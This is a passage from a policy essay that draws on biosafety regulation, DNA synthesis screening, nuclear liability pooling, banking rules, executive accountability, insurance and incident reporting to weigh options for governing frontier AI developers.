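Almost all the participants at Asilomar were life scientists. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that year that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. The organisers also limited the agenda to laboratory hazards, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. A treaty banning biological weapons came into force the month after the conference, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, was secretly building a weapons programme that would use the new techniques. No condition on an American grant could have stopped that programme, but the most influential early discussion of the technology had dealt only with accidents.

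The organisers' defenders reply that the scientists acted before anyone was known to have been harmed, while most safety rules follow a disaster. A narrow agenda also helped the scientists agree within four days. From 1978 NIH relaxed its rules as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared.

That is a good defence of acting early, but it doesn't explain why the scientists had to act without the public. Citizens soon joined in. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, and several other towns, local boards examined the federal rules and sometimes added to them. *Issues in Science and Technology* therefore describes the biologists' self-policing as a small part of a longer negotiation.

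Biologists also had a financial reason to observe the 1974 moratorium, because they knew that the agency that paid for much of their work was about to write rules. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. AI developers had raised their money from investors who wanted them to go faster, and no leading developer is known to have paused.

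### Bird flu and the search for an earlier review

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Supporters of the research said it would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared that the altered virus could escape from a laboratory or that someone could recreate it to cause harm.

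NIH had helped pay for both projects, yet the US government confronted the danger only when the papers were ready for publication. In December 2011 a federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out important details. Flu researchers then suspended such experiments for about a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and reversed its advice, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six on Fouchier's. The Dutch government had meanwhile treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export and made him apply for a licence, which it granted.

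A review at publication, like a review of an AI model at release, comes too late. American officials spent the next fourteen years trying to move the decision earlier.

| Policy | Research covered | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 agents and toxins | Funding agencies |
| 2014 | The same | A committee at the institution, which reported to the funder |
| 2017 | Work likely to create or use enhanced pandemic pathogens | A panel at the health department, before funding |
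| 2024 (never took effect) | Both earlier categories, with a longer list of agents | The institution and the funder, with department review for the most dangerous work |
| 2026 | Any biological agent, judged by seven dangerous outcomes | The institution, the funder and a single government-wide panel |

The government also paused funding for some experiments on flu and two coronaviruses from October 2014 until the 2017 policy was ready. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the federal panel for the riskiest work reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all go ahead unchanged. The panel may have reviewed so few because few projects qualified, but the agencies that wanted to fund the research also decided which projects it saw.

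The 2024 policy would have kept that arrangement. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (work that makes a microbe more harmful). The order also required officials to replace the policy within 120 days, but they took more than fourteen months.

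### The 2026 ban

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent spread more easily, helping it resist medicines and reviving an extinct one.

A scientist must state in writing whether a proposal falls, or might fall, into the banned category. If it might, she and a review group of at least five experts at her institution analyse the risks and benefits. If the agency wants to fund the work, the scientist and the group add a plan for keeping the experiment out of the banned category. The government-wide panel then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. It can also check up to a quarter of the statements from scientists that their work raised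 no concern. If a funded experiment turns out to be in the banned category, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding immediately and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. Recipients must also accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. This exposes them to the False Claims Act, under which someone who knowingly obtains public money through a false statement can owe three times the government's loss.

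The American Society for Microbiology objects to the breadth of the ban and said it would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He reads it as covering the bird flu experiments of 2011, and he likes the separate treatment of borderline work because no list could anticipate everything. The policy excludes outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely, so it is narrower than the seven headings suggest. But a scientist who risks five years without grants may avoid useful research close to what the policy bans, and the policy sets no penalty for an official who refuses too much research.

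The funding agencies set up the panel, which is called independent, and they have to hear its advice but not follow it. *Reason* notes that oversight truly separate from the funders would need an act of Congress. The old Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest. No agency appears to have published detailed guidance by early December 2026, and the 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the panel are in place.

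### Private money and the list of select agents

In 2022 researchers at Boston University made a hybrid of two strains of the coronavirus. NIH asked why the researchers had not consulted it. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself, and that its own biosafety committee and the city's health agency had approved them. Researchers in Canada had earlier rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, with money from an American drug company.

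The 2026 policy only partly closes this gap. A university that takes federal money for life sciences must report its risky privately funded projects once a year. A company that takes none is "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though refusing may count against it if it later applies for federal money. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would take a new statute. Trump's order had given officials 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal funds, including a proposal to Congress, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Eight months after that deadline, the policy left the matter to a working group.

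The federal rules on dangerous microbes and toxins do bind everyone. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician with ties to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria by mail, and Congress responded by regulating transfers of dangerous microbes. After the anthrax letters of 2001 it regulated possession too. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, any person or company that holds one of roughly sixty listed microbes and toxins must register with the health or agriculture department. The FBI checks the people who will have access, and inspectors visit the laboratory. Unregistered possession is a crime. In 2007 officials halted all work on listed microbes and toxins at Texas A&M University because it had not reported infections among its staff, and the university later paid a $1 million fine.

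People can see from a list exactly what they may not hold, which matters if they can go to prison for holding it, but a list goes out of date. The virus that caused the SARS epidemic of 2003 was not on the list until 2012. A newly designed organism has no name to list and may not closely resemble anything already there. The 2026 funding policy is based on outcomes instead, which covers new organisms but leaves more to argue about. Biological regulation uses the list where the penalty is prison and the outcome test where the penalty is mostly lost funding. Legislators face the same choice with AI, between a fixed computing threshold and an official's power to designate a model.

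### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories usually buy synthetic DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. A careful company first checks the customer, including whether the person exists, works at a real institution and has a plausible use for the order. Software then compares the sequence with databases of dangerous microbes and toxins. If either check raises a concern, a specialist reviews the order and may question the customer, refuse to fill it or tell the authorities. Vermeer argues that physical things are much easier to govern than information, and this screening happens at the last point before the sequence is made into a physical molecule.

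Most large DNA suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, but a buyer needs to find only one that doesn't. Even if AI makes a pathogen easier to design, someone still has to make it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for mandatory screening in the United States. The letter was easy for them to sign because DNA companies would bear the cost of screening.

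On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a DNA screening policy, NSTM-6. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science money will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers and keep records for eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, will approve the screening software and test suppliers with mock orders. The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, which must refuse any job that approved software has not cleared. Full enforcement begins in October 2027.

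Tests show why suppliers' own assurances are not enough. In one FBI-approved exercise, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent disguised orders to dozens of suppliers, and nearly all of them shipped. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft found that AI could redesign toxins so that some screening software missed them. Software updates closed most, but not all, of that gap. Regulators have been moving from asking whether a sequence resembles a known threat to asking what it does. Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that a standard based on function was due in mid-October, but the guidance for applying it had still not appeared.

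*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also calls for disclosures to stay vague enough that a criminal cannot tell which supplier might let an order through. This is sensible for security, but it means the public cannot see which companies fail. An agency could publish overall results each year, give the details to a congressional committee in private and remove suppliers from the certified list if they keep failing.

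Like other conditions on research money, NSTM-6 does not cover privately funded buyers. Suppliers that sell to both publicly and privately funded buyers may screen everyone, but a supplier with only privately funded buyers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would go further, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law covering every supplier in the American market. If neither passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

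Britain's October 2024 guidance asks suppliers to screen but does not require it. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to spread abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. This should work for suppliers that want those customers, but about a third of the world's suppliers are in China, according to *ChinaTalk*, and some of them may do well enough without American business.

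### Checks by compute providers

Few organisations own enough chips to train a large AI model, so many rent them from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed that these companies verify their largest customers, record what those customers use and help the government enforce its rules. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department had proposed a narrower rule that would require cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report any who were training large models. The Biden administration left office without making the rule final.

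The customer check would be similar to the one for DNA. A provider would establish who controls the company renting the chips and where its money comes from. It could not inspect the work as a DNA supplier inspects an order, because customers expect their code and data to stay private, but it could see from the bill how much computing they use. A modern training chip might perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, after allowing for idle time. Reaching the 10^26 operations that trigger California's law would then take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days. A customer of that size would be hard to overlook. However, the provider might not know whether the chips were training one model, training several or answering users' questions, and a customer could split the work between providers. Someone running a stolen model would need far fewer chips and might look like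 any other small business.

American law has for decades required banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to failures that had let criminals launder hundreds of millions of dollars, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Because banks fear penalties for reporting too little, they file more than four million reports a year, and officials can investigate only a small share. A compute provider would need a narrower test for reporting than suspicion. It could report every customer above a fixed level of use, and below that level only those who failed an identity check.

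These checks would be weakest for the most important AI companies. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so they would be vetting themselves. A DNA company can easily refuse an order worth a few hundred dollars, but a computing supplier would find it harder to refuse Anthropic, whose commitments to its suppliers run to hundreds of billions. Some of those suppliers also own competing models, so they should not examine a rival's training runs. A regulator could still compare a supplier's records with what the developer had reported. The supplier would only have to hand over the usage figures and, if a regulator or court ordered it, switch off the chips.

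### The government as a customer

The federal government pays for a little over half of all research at American universities, so a five-year funding ban could close a laboratory. Losing federal money would hurt a large AI company much less. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if paid in a single year, that is half of 1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. A month later OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to federal agencies for $1. A supplier willing to give its product away for prestige, or in the hope of later sales, will not change how it trains models just to keep that income.

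Procurement conditions have worked when the government bought from companies across the whole economy. For sixty years an executive order barred federal contractors from discriminating against workers, and it covered companies that employed about a fifth of the American workforce. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which shows how easily a president can remove such conditions. Their content also depends on the priorities of whoever is in office. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to require that the language models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral, which is a different concern from whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

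Courts limit what a president can demand through contracts. In 2021 President Biden told federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated. Several appeals courts blocked the rule, reasoning that the procurement statute is meant to make government buying efficient and does not let a president make health policy. Under that reasoning, a requirement to test the models that agencies use would probably be upheld. A requirement to test every model a supplier trains, including those it keeps for its own research, would be easier to defend if Congress had authorised it. Congress could follow NIH, which applies its rules to the whole of any institution it funds because the danger of an experiment does not depend on who funds it.

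The government also controls things that AI companies need more than its money, such as land, power connections and permission to export chips. In January 2025 President Biden signed an order offering federal sites for AI data centres to companies that would meet security standards and assess their models' risks to national security. President Trump revoked the order that July but kept the idea of using federal land. Such an offer gives officials leverage while a company is short of electricity, but they lose most of it once the data centre is running, unless the government can end the lease when the company breaches it.

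A 1962 law lets bank regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks as if the banks were doing the work themselves, and in 2019 Federal Reserve examiners reportedly visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia. As banks come to depend on AI models, regulators could use the same power to ask developers for test results and incident records. A developer could accept losing one federal contract, but it would find it much harder to give up every bank in the country as a customer. However, the regulators would be concerned with the safety of banks, so a model that endangered only other people would fall outside their remit.

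## Liability, insurance and personal responsibility

Conditions on grants and contracts bind only companies that want the money, but victims can sue any company with assets to lose. In an ordinary American negligence case, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The company has to hand over relevant documents, and its managers may have to answer questions under oath. A court is therefore a forum in Bovens's sense, and a jury of citizens often gives the verdict. But most cases settle before a verdict, frequently on confidential terms.

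The threat of a lawsuit can also change decisions before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. It prevents $50 million of expected harm, so a company that would have to pay for the whole accident should buy it. A company with only $500 million can't lose more than that, so the safeguard reduces its expected loss by only $5 million, and it has a financial reason not to buy it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance can help, because an insurer that would have to pay for the accident has a reason to insist on the safeguard.

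### The nuclear bargain

*The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why Congress passed that law in 1957. Congress wanted to make money available to the public after a nuclear accident, and to remove the fear of enormous claims that was keeping private companies out of the industry. At first, private insurers covered $60 million and the government promised another $500 million. Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with money from reactor owners.

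Under the current rules, money for victims comes in layers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out.

1. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor. They pay this "retrospective premium" only after an accident. With 95 reactors in the pool, it would raise $15.0 billion, or $15.8 billion with a 5 per cent surcharge.
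3. The industry's liability ends at about $16.3 billion, the sum of the two layers. Congress then decides whether to provide more, but the act does not say where the money would come from.

The private insurance is cheap. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*, $500 million is the most the policy will pay over its whole life. The shared layer could take more than six years to collect in full, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year.

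The act also simplifies claims. The reactor's owner is liable even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, so victims don't have to work out which company made the mistake. After a severe release, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not spend, and families returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the total at about $71 million, including legal costs. Around 2,000 people who blamed the accident for their illnesses lost in court because they could not prove they had received enough radiation to cause those illnesses.

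No American accident has yet used up the first layer, so nobody has tested the second.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents they could cause. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that without the act, victims might spend years suing a bankrupt electricity company.

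The Price-Anderson Act gives victims of a moderate nuclear accident a more reliable source of money than an ordinary lawsuit would, but it also relieves reactor owners of the cost of an extreme one. How much owners benefit depends on how likely an extreme accident is. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the benefit at about $22 million per reactor a year in 1990, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000 in 2008.

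The subsidy for small reactors is more obvious. The operator of a plant built from NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would pay nothing into the shared layer and would need at most $74 million of insurance. The federal government would pay for damage above that, up to a total of $560 million.

In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld the cap on liability for nuclear accidents against a challenge from people who lived near planned reactors in North Carolina. It relied partly on Congress's promise to take whatever action was necessary if damages exceeded the cap. Elected representatives would decide how much more victims received, but the victims would have no enforceable right to a particular amount.

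The shared layer also does little to punish carelessness. After a $10.5 billion accident, insurance would pay the first $500 million, and the owner of each reactor in the pool would owe about $105 million per reactor, including the one whose operators caused the accident. The risk of losing the reactor and the threat of action by the commission give owners stronger reasons to be careful.

### Five developers instead of 95 reactors

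Five AI developers could set up a pool of the same size.

| | Each of 95 reactors | Each of five AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the $15.0 billion layer | $158 million | $3.0 billion |
| Share with the 5 per cent surcharge | $165.9 million | $3.15 billion |
| Most that anyone pays in one year | $24.7 million | $469 million |
| Share, with surcharge, if one member cannot pay and the rest make up the difference | $168 million | $3.94 billion |

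Each developer would owe $3.15 billion, 19 times as much as a single reactor, though a company with twenty reactors would already owe $3.3 billion. For a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion, that is about 8 per cent of a year's revenue. The largest developers could afford a much bigger pool.

The small number of members is more worrying. If one of 95 reactors cannot pay, each of the others owes about 1% more, but if one of five developers goes bankrupt, each of the others owes 25% more. An accident that bankrupted one developer might also drive away the other developers' customers just as those developers had to pay.

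A small pool gives its members a stronger reason to watch one another, because in a pool of five each developer pays a fifth of the bill for any member's accident. The developer at fault would still pass the other four-fifths on to the rest. Congress could reduce this problem by making that developer pay the first few billion dollars alone. It could also base shares on revenue or computing power, so that the smallest member would not owe as much as Google.

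### Owners' money in banking

Banking law makes owners put up money before anything goes wrong. Suppose a bank lends $100, of which $90 came from depositors and $10 from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay $6, the shareholders lose $6 and the depositors lose nothing. International rules generally require shareholders' money to equal at least 7 per cent of the bank's assets, counting risky loans more heavily than safe ones. A bank that falls below this level must restrict dividends and bonuses, so its owners and managers lose income long before it fails.

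Deposit insurance can weaken this discipline. Insured depositors have little reason to ask what their bank does with their money, and until 1993 every American bank paid the same rate for the insurance, regardless of the risks it took. The owners of the failing savings institutions of the 1980s had almost nothing left to lose, so they could make risky investments with insured deposits, keep any profits and leave the losses to the insurer. The cleanup cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

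The FDIC now charges the riskiest banks more than ten times the rate it charges the safest. But premiums are hard to maintain when there hasn't been a recent disaster. From 1996 to 2006, more than nine in ten banks paid nothing because the deposit insurance fund had reached its target. After the government protected the uninsured depositors of two failed banks in 2023, the FDIC recovered the cost, about $16 billion, by charging more than 100 banking groups a retrospective premium like the nuclear industry's.

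Even well-designed capital rules may not affect the people who make the decisions. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers both collapsed in 2008, and their shareholders lost most or all of their money. Yet the law professor Lucian Bebchuk and colleagues calculated that, between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns together took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman about $1 billion.

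### Signing the accounts

When Congress questioned Enron's former chief executive in 2002 about the company's accounts, he said he was not an accountant. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made that excuse harder to use. The chief executive and chief financial officer of every public company must now certify in writing that they have reviewed each financial report, that it contains no material falsehood as far as they know, and that they have tested the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report risks up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the false certification was wilful.

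Prosecutors have rarely convicted executives of falsely certifying financial reports, a charge that requires a jury to find that the executive knew the reports were false. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged with the offense, was acquitted in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to their part in the fraud.

The evidence on behaviour is more encouraging but mixed. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, companies made less use of accounting estimates to improve their reported profits and more use of real decisions, such as cutting research or advertising. The act changed many things at once, so nobody can say how much of this came from requiring executives to certify financial reports. If an AI developer's executives had to certify a list of safety tests, they might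 similarly do those tests well and neglect dangers not on the list.

### Britain's senior managers

After the 2008 crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions, an example of Bovens's "problem of many hands". Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, a bank must give regulators a map showing who is responsible for what, and regulators must approve each senior manager. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can punish the manager responsible for that area only if they prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

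In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the head of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The same year, TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former technology chief, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the main supplier was ready.

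There have been few such cases, and nobody has stood trial for the related crime of recklessly causing a bank to fail. Regulators say the regime works mainly by making managers more careful. In their 2020 evaluation, more than nine in ten firms agreed that it had improved behaviour, but firms may have given the answer they thought their regulator wanted. In 2025 the government proposed halving the regime's burden on firms.

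The map of responsibilities would be the easiest part to copy for AI. A developer would name the people responsible for securing the weights, approving internal use and deciding on release. Each of them would have to show what they had done about the risks they knew of, but would not have to guarantee that a model was safe, which nobody can honestly do.

An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, goes further and proposes that executives who certify a model without due care, or override safety findings, face liability that neither the company nor its insurers can cover. Executives would then bear the penalty themselves, but if the standard of care is vague, cautious people may refuse these jobs and leave them to reckless ones. David Sacks, a member of the White House AI task force, has suggested using executives' insurance instead. If a company's own controls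 had reported a safety problem, its insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the directors and officers.

### Bills that point in opposite directions

Members of Congress have proposed both more and less liability for AI developers. According to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill in June 2025 that would protect developers from many lawsuits over their software's errors if they disclosed how their models worked. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals who used the software would remain responsible for their work. The bill would not protect reckless developers.

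In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that would let people harmed by AI sue for negligence or under strict liability, which applies even when a company has been careful. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (Stone, 2026) adds that the draft would cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. Two days later the White House asked Congress to shield developers from state penalties when other people use their models unlawfully, according to Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*.

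That autumn's security incidents gave supporters of liability new arguments. In October Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). This matters because third parties include people who never agreed to a developer's terms of use. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and were preparing bills on liability and independent testing, according to *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026).

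Courts may be able to hold AI developers liable without new legislation from Congress. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary safety standards already carry legal weight. In 1932 an American court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although most tugboats had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save. By the same reasoning, a court could find an AI developer negligent for ignoring the government's voluntary risk guidance, which suggests having a plan to halt dangerous development. A court could certainly use the guidance as evidence, but the victim would still have to prove that the missing plan caused the harm.

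### A plan for compulsory insurance

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes compulsory insurance for a few leading developers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a stake in the idea, but he also explains how such a law could fail. If it required only $100 million of cover and let insurers exclude catastrophes, insurers would compete on price and do little to make AI safer. The largest AI companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

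He would instead require at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, ban self-insurance and accept only financially strong insurers. Ordinary insurers are unlikely to offer this, so he wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as reactor owners did to cover damage to their own plants. If developers refused, the government could make insurers create a joint pool.

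A mutual insurer could borrow engineers from its members and spread the cost of safety research among them. It could also let five developers agree to be lenient with one another. Trout identifies a related danger in negligence law, under which courts often judge a company by its industry's usual practice. A single insurer for the whole industry could save money by keeping that standard low. Strict liability would remove this incentive, because the insurer would have to pay even if the dangerous practice was common.

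### Losses larger than any firm

Trout estimates that even the biggest companies can buy no more than about $20 billion of property and liability insurance in total. AI developers can get much less. Munich Re offers a policy that covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, who runs an AI insurer, said that developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

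Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. If a disaster did $1 trillion of damage, a pool modelled on the nuclear industry's would pay less than 2 per cent of it. Liability beyond the amount that would bankrupt a company gives it no further incentive to prevent harm.

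Trout answers that measures against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of larger ones with similar causes. He also suggests that the government could charge developers premiums for the risks private insurers won't take. That would discourage dangerous work even if the premiums could never cover the worst case. But officials would still need a way to set the price, and no payment can compensate the dead, so for these risks the power to stop a model matters more than a fund.

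### Harms that are hard to trace

If a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong drug and a doctor prescribes it, the patient may be unable to show whether the doctor or the software was at fault. Kierans and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for general-purpose models, which work across many fields with less supervision. Lorica describes the same difficulty in dividing blame between a model's developer and the company that uses it. Blame could also be hard to assign if an attacker used three different models and a textbook, or a stolen copy of a model whose owner is unknown.

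The law could help by changing who has to prove what. A directive that the European Commission abandoned in 2025 would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system and, if the company refused, presume that it had been careless. Kierans and colleagues also point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties they failed to keep out. On that principle, a developer that guarded its model weights badly would be liable for harm a thief caused with them.

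Congress could go further and make the developer alone liable for certain catastrophes, as it did with reactor owners. For ordinary harms this would be a mistake, because a hospital that used a model carelessly would escape responsibility. Sole liability also wouldn't help anyone who could not connect the harm to a model. Residents near Three Mile Island did not have to argue about which company was responsible, but many still lost their cases because they could not prove what had made them ill.

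### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but they have almost none for AI catastrophes, and Lorica doubts that a market can work without them. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year. Cover for a reactor site costs about 0.2 per cent. The difference reflects how little insurers know about AI as well as how dangerous they think it is.

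Insurers can cover technologies that have no track record, as they did with the first commercial reactors. Trout finds that they have done reasonably well with new dangers they recognised and badly with those they had not considered. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only about a third of that year's premiums in claims. But they had excluded many of the worst scenarios from their policies, so this record is weaker evidence about catastrophes than it seems.

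Insurers are now doing the same with AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states. One reason is that a fault in a single popular model could lead thousands of its business users to claim at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not this kind of linked loss, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

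### Where liability can work

Most harms from AI will be far smaller than a catastrophe, and courts can already deal with many of them. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI search summary contained a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading the summary. In this case, Wolf River can identify the false statement, its publisher and at least some of the lost sales, and Google can easily afford to pay.

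Insurers can also require safeguards before they cover such harms. Cyber insurers, for example, began to require customers to protect accounts with more than a password. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite two older examples: Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers funded to test electrical products, and an insurers' institute that rated cars for crash safety and campaigned for airbags. The three writers sell AI insurance, and public regulation also made cars safer, so these examples are better evidence of what insurers can do than of how much they achieved.

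An insurer that covers a hospital's use of an AI model could ask for test results, require a doctor to approve prescriptions, and check again when the policy comes up for renewal. If the insurer refused cover, the hospital might choose another model, and the developer would lose a customer without any regulator acting. But insurers usually keep what they learn private, so patients at other hospitals might never hear why the first hospital switched.

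## Incident reports, investigations and whistleblowers

The law requires some companies to tell the government when something goes wrong, although insurers may keep quiet about the faults they find. The accident at Three Mile Island showed why such reports need a deadline and somebody to receive them. The accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, and the plant's staff rang the regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shortly after 7 a.m. They reached an answering service because the officials on duty were on their way to work, and the NRC did not learn of the accident until about 7:45 a.m.

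### Calls, forms and filings

The NRC now staffs an operations centre around the clock. Under eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, a reactor's operator must call the centre within an hour of declaring an emergency. The operator has four hours to report an unplanned emergency shutdown or a safety event about which it plans a news release, and eight hours to report that the plant is seriously degraded or that a radioactively contaminated person has gone to an outside hospital. It must call again if conditions get worse, and it must report any plant behaviour it doesn't understand, so it cannot wait until it has a full explanation.

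The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually posts these reports on its website within days, with the plant's name. For many events, the company must also file a written account of the cause and the repairs within 60 days, and the agency publishes that too. A rule change described in the NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut back reports of events with little or no safety significance. An AI regulator would need a similar filter, or it would receive more reports of minor oddities than it could handle, as the Treasury does with banks' reports of suspicious transactions.

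Laboratories that hold listed microbes and toxins must tell federal officials immediately about a theft, loss or release, and file a form within seven days. Even a torn glove that may have exposed a worker can count as a release. Richard Henkel and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 639 reports of releases, 88 reports of losses and no confirmed thefts between 2004 and 2010. Eleven laboratory workers caught infections, and none died. In the late 2010s, laboratories typically reported around 200 releases a year.

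The government publishes annual totals but does not name the laboratories. A 2002 law keeps such details out of public records because a list of who holds anthrax would help a thief. The law also prevents neighbours from learning that a nearby laboratory has repeated accidents. Texas A&M's unreported infections became public in 2007 because the Sunshine Project, the group that had asked biosafety committees for their minutes, obtained the university's records under a Texas law.

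Publicly traded companies must tell investors about anything "material". Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) explain in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an event that may never happen, courts consider both its probability and its size. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1 billion could therefore be material to a company worth $5 billion but not to one worth $2 trillion.

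Since 2023 a company has had to report a material cyberattack in a public filing within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. It may not unreasonably delay that decision. Concealment can be expensive. Yahoo's security staff learned in December 2014 that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts, but the company didn't tell investors until September 2016. Yahoo and its successor paid $35 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and $80 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit. Executives who knowingly certify false reports also risk prison.

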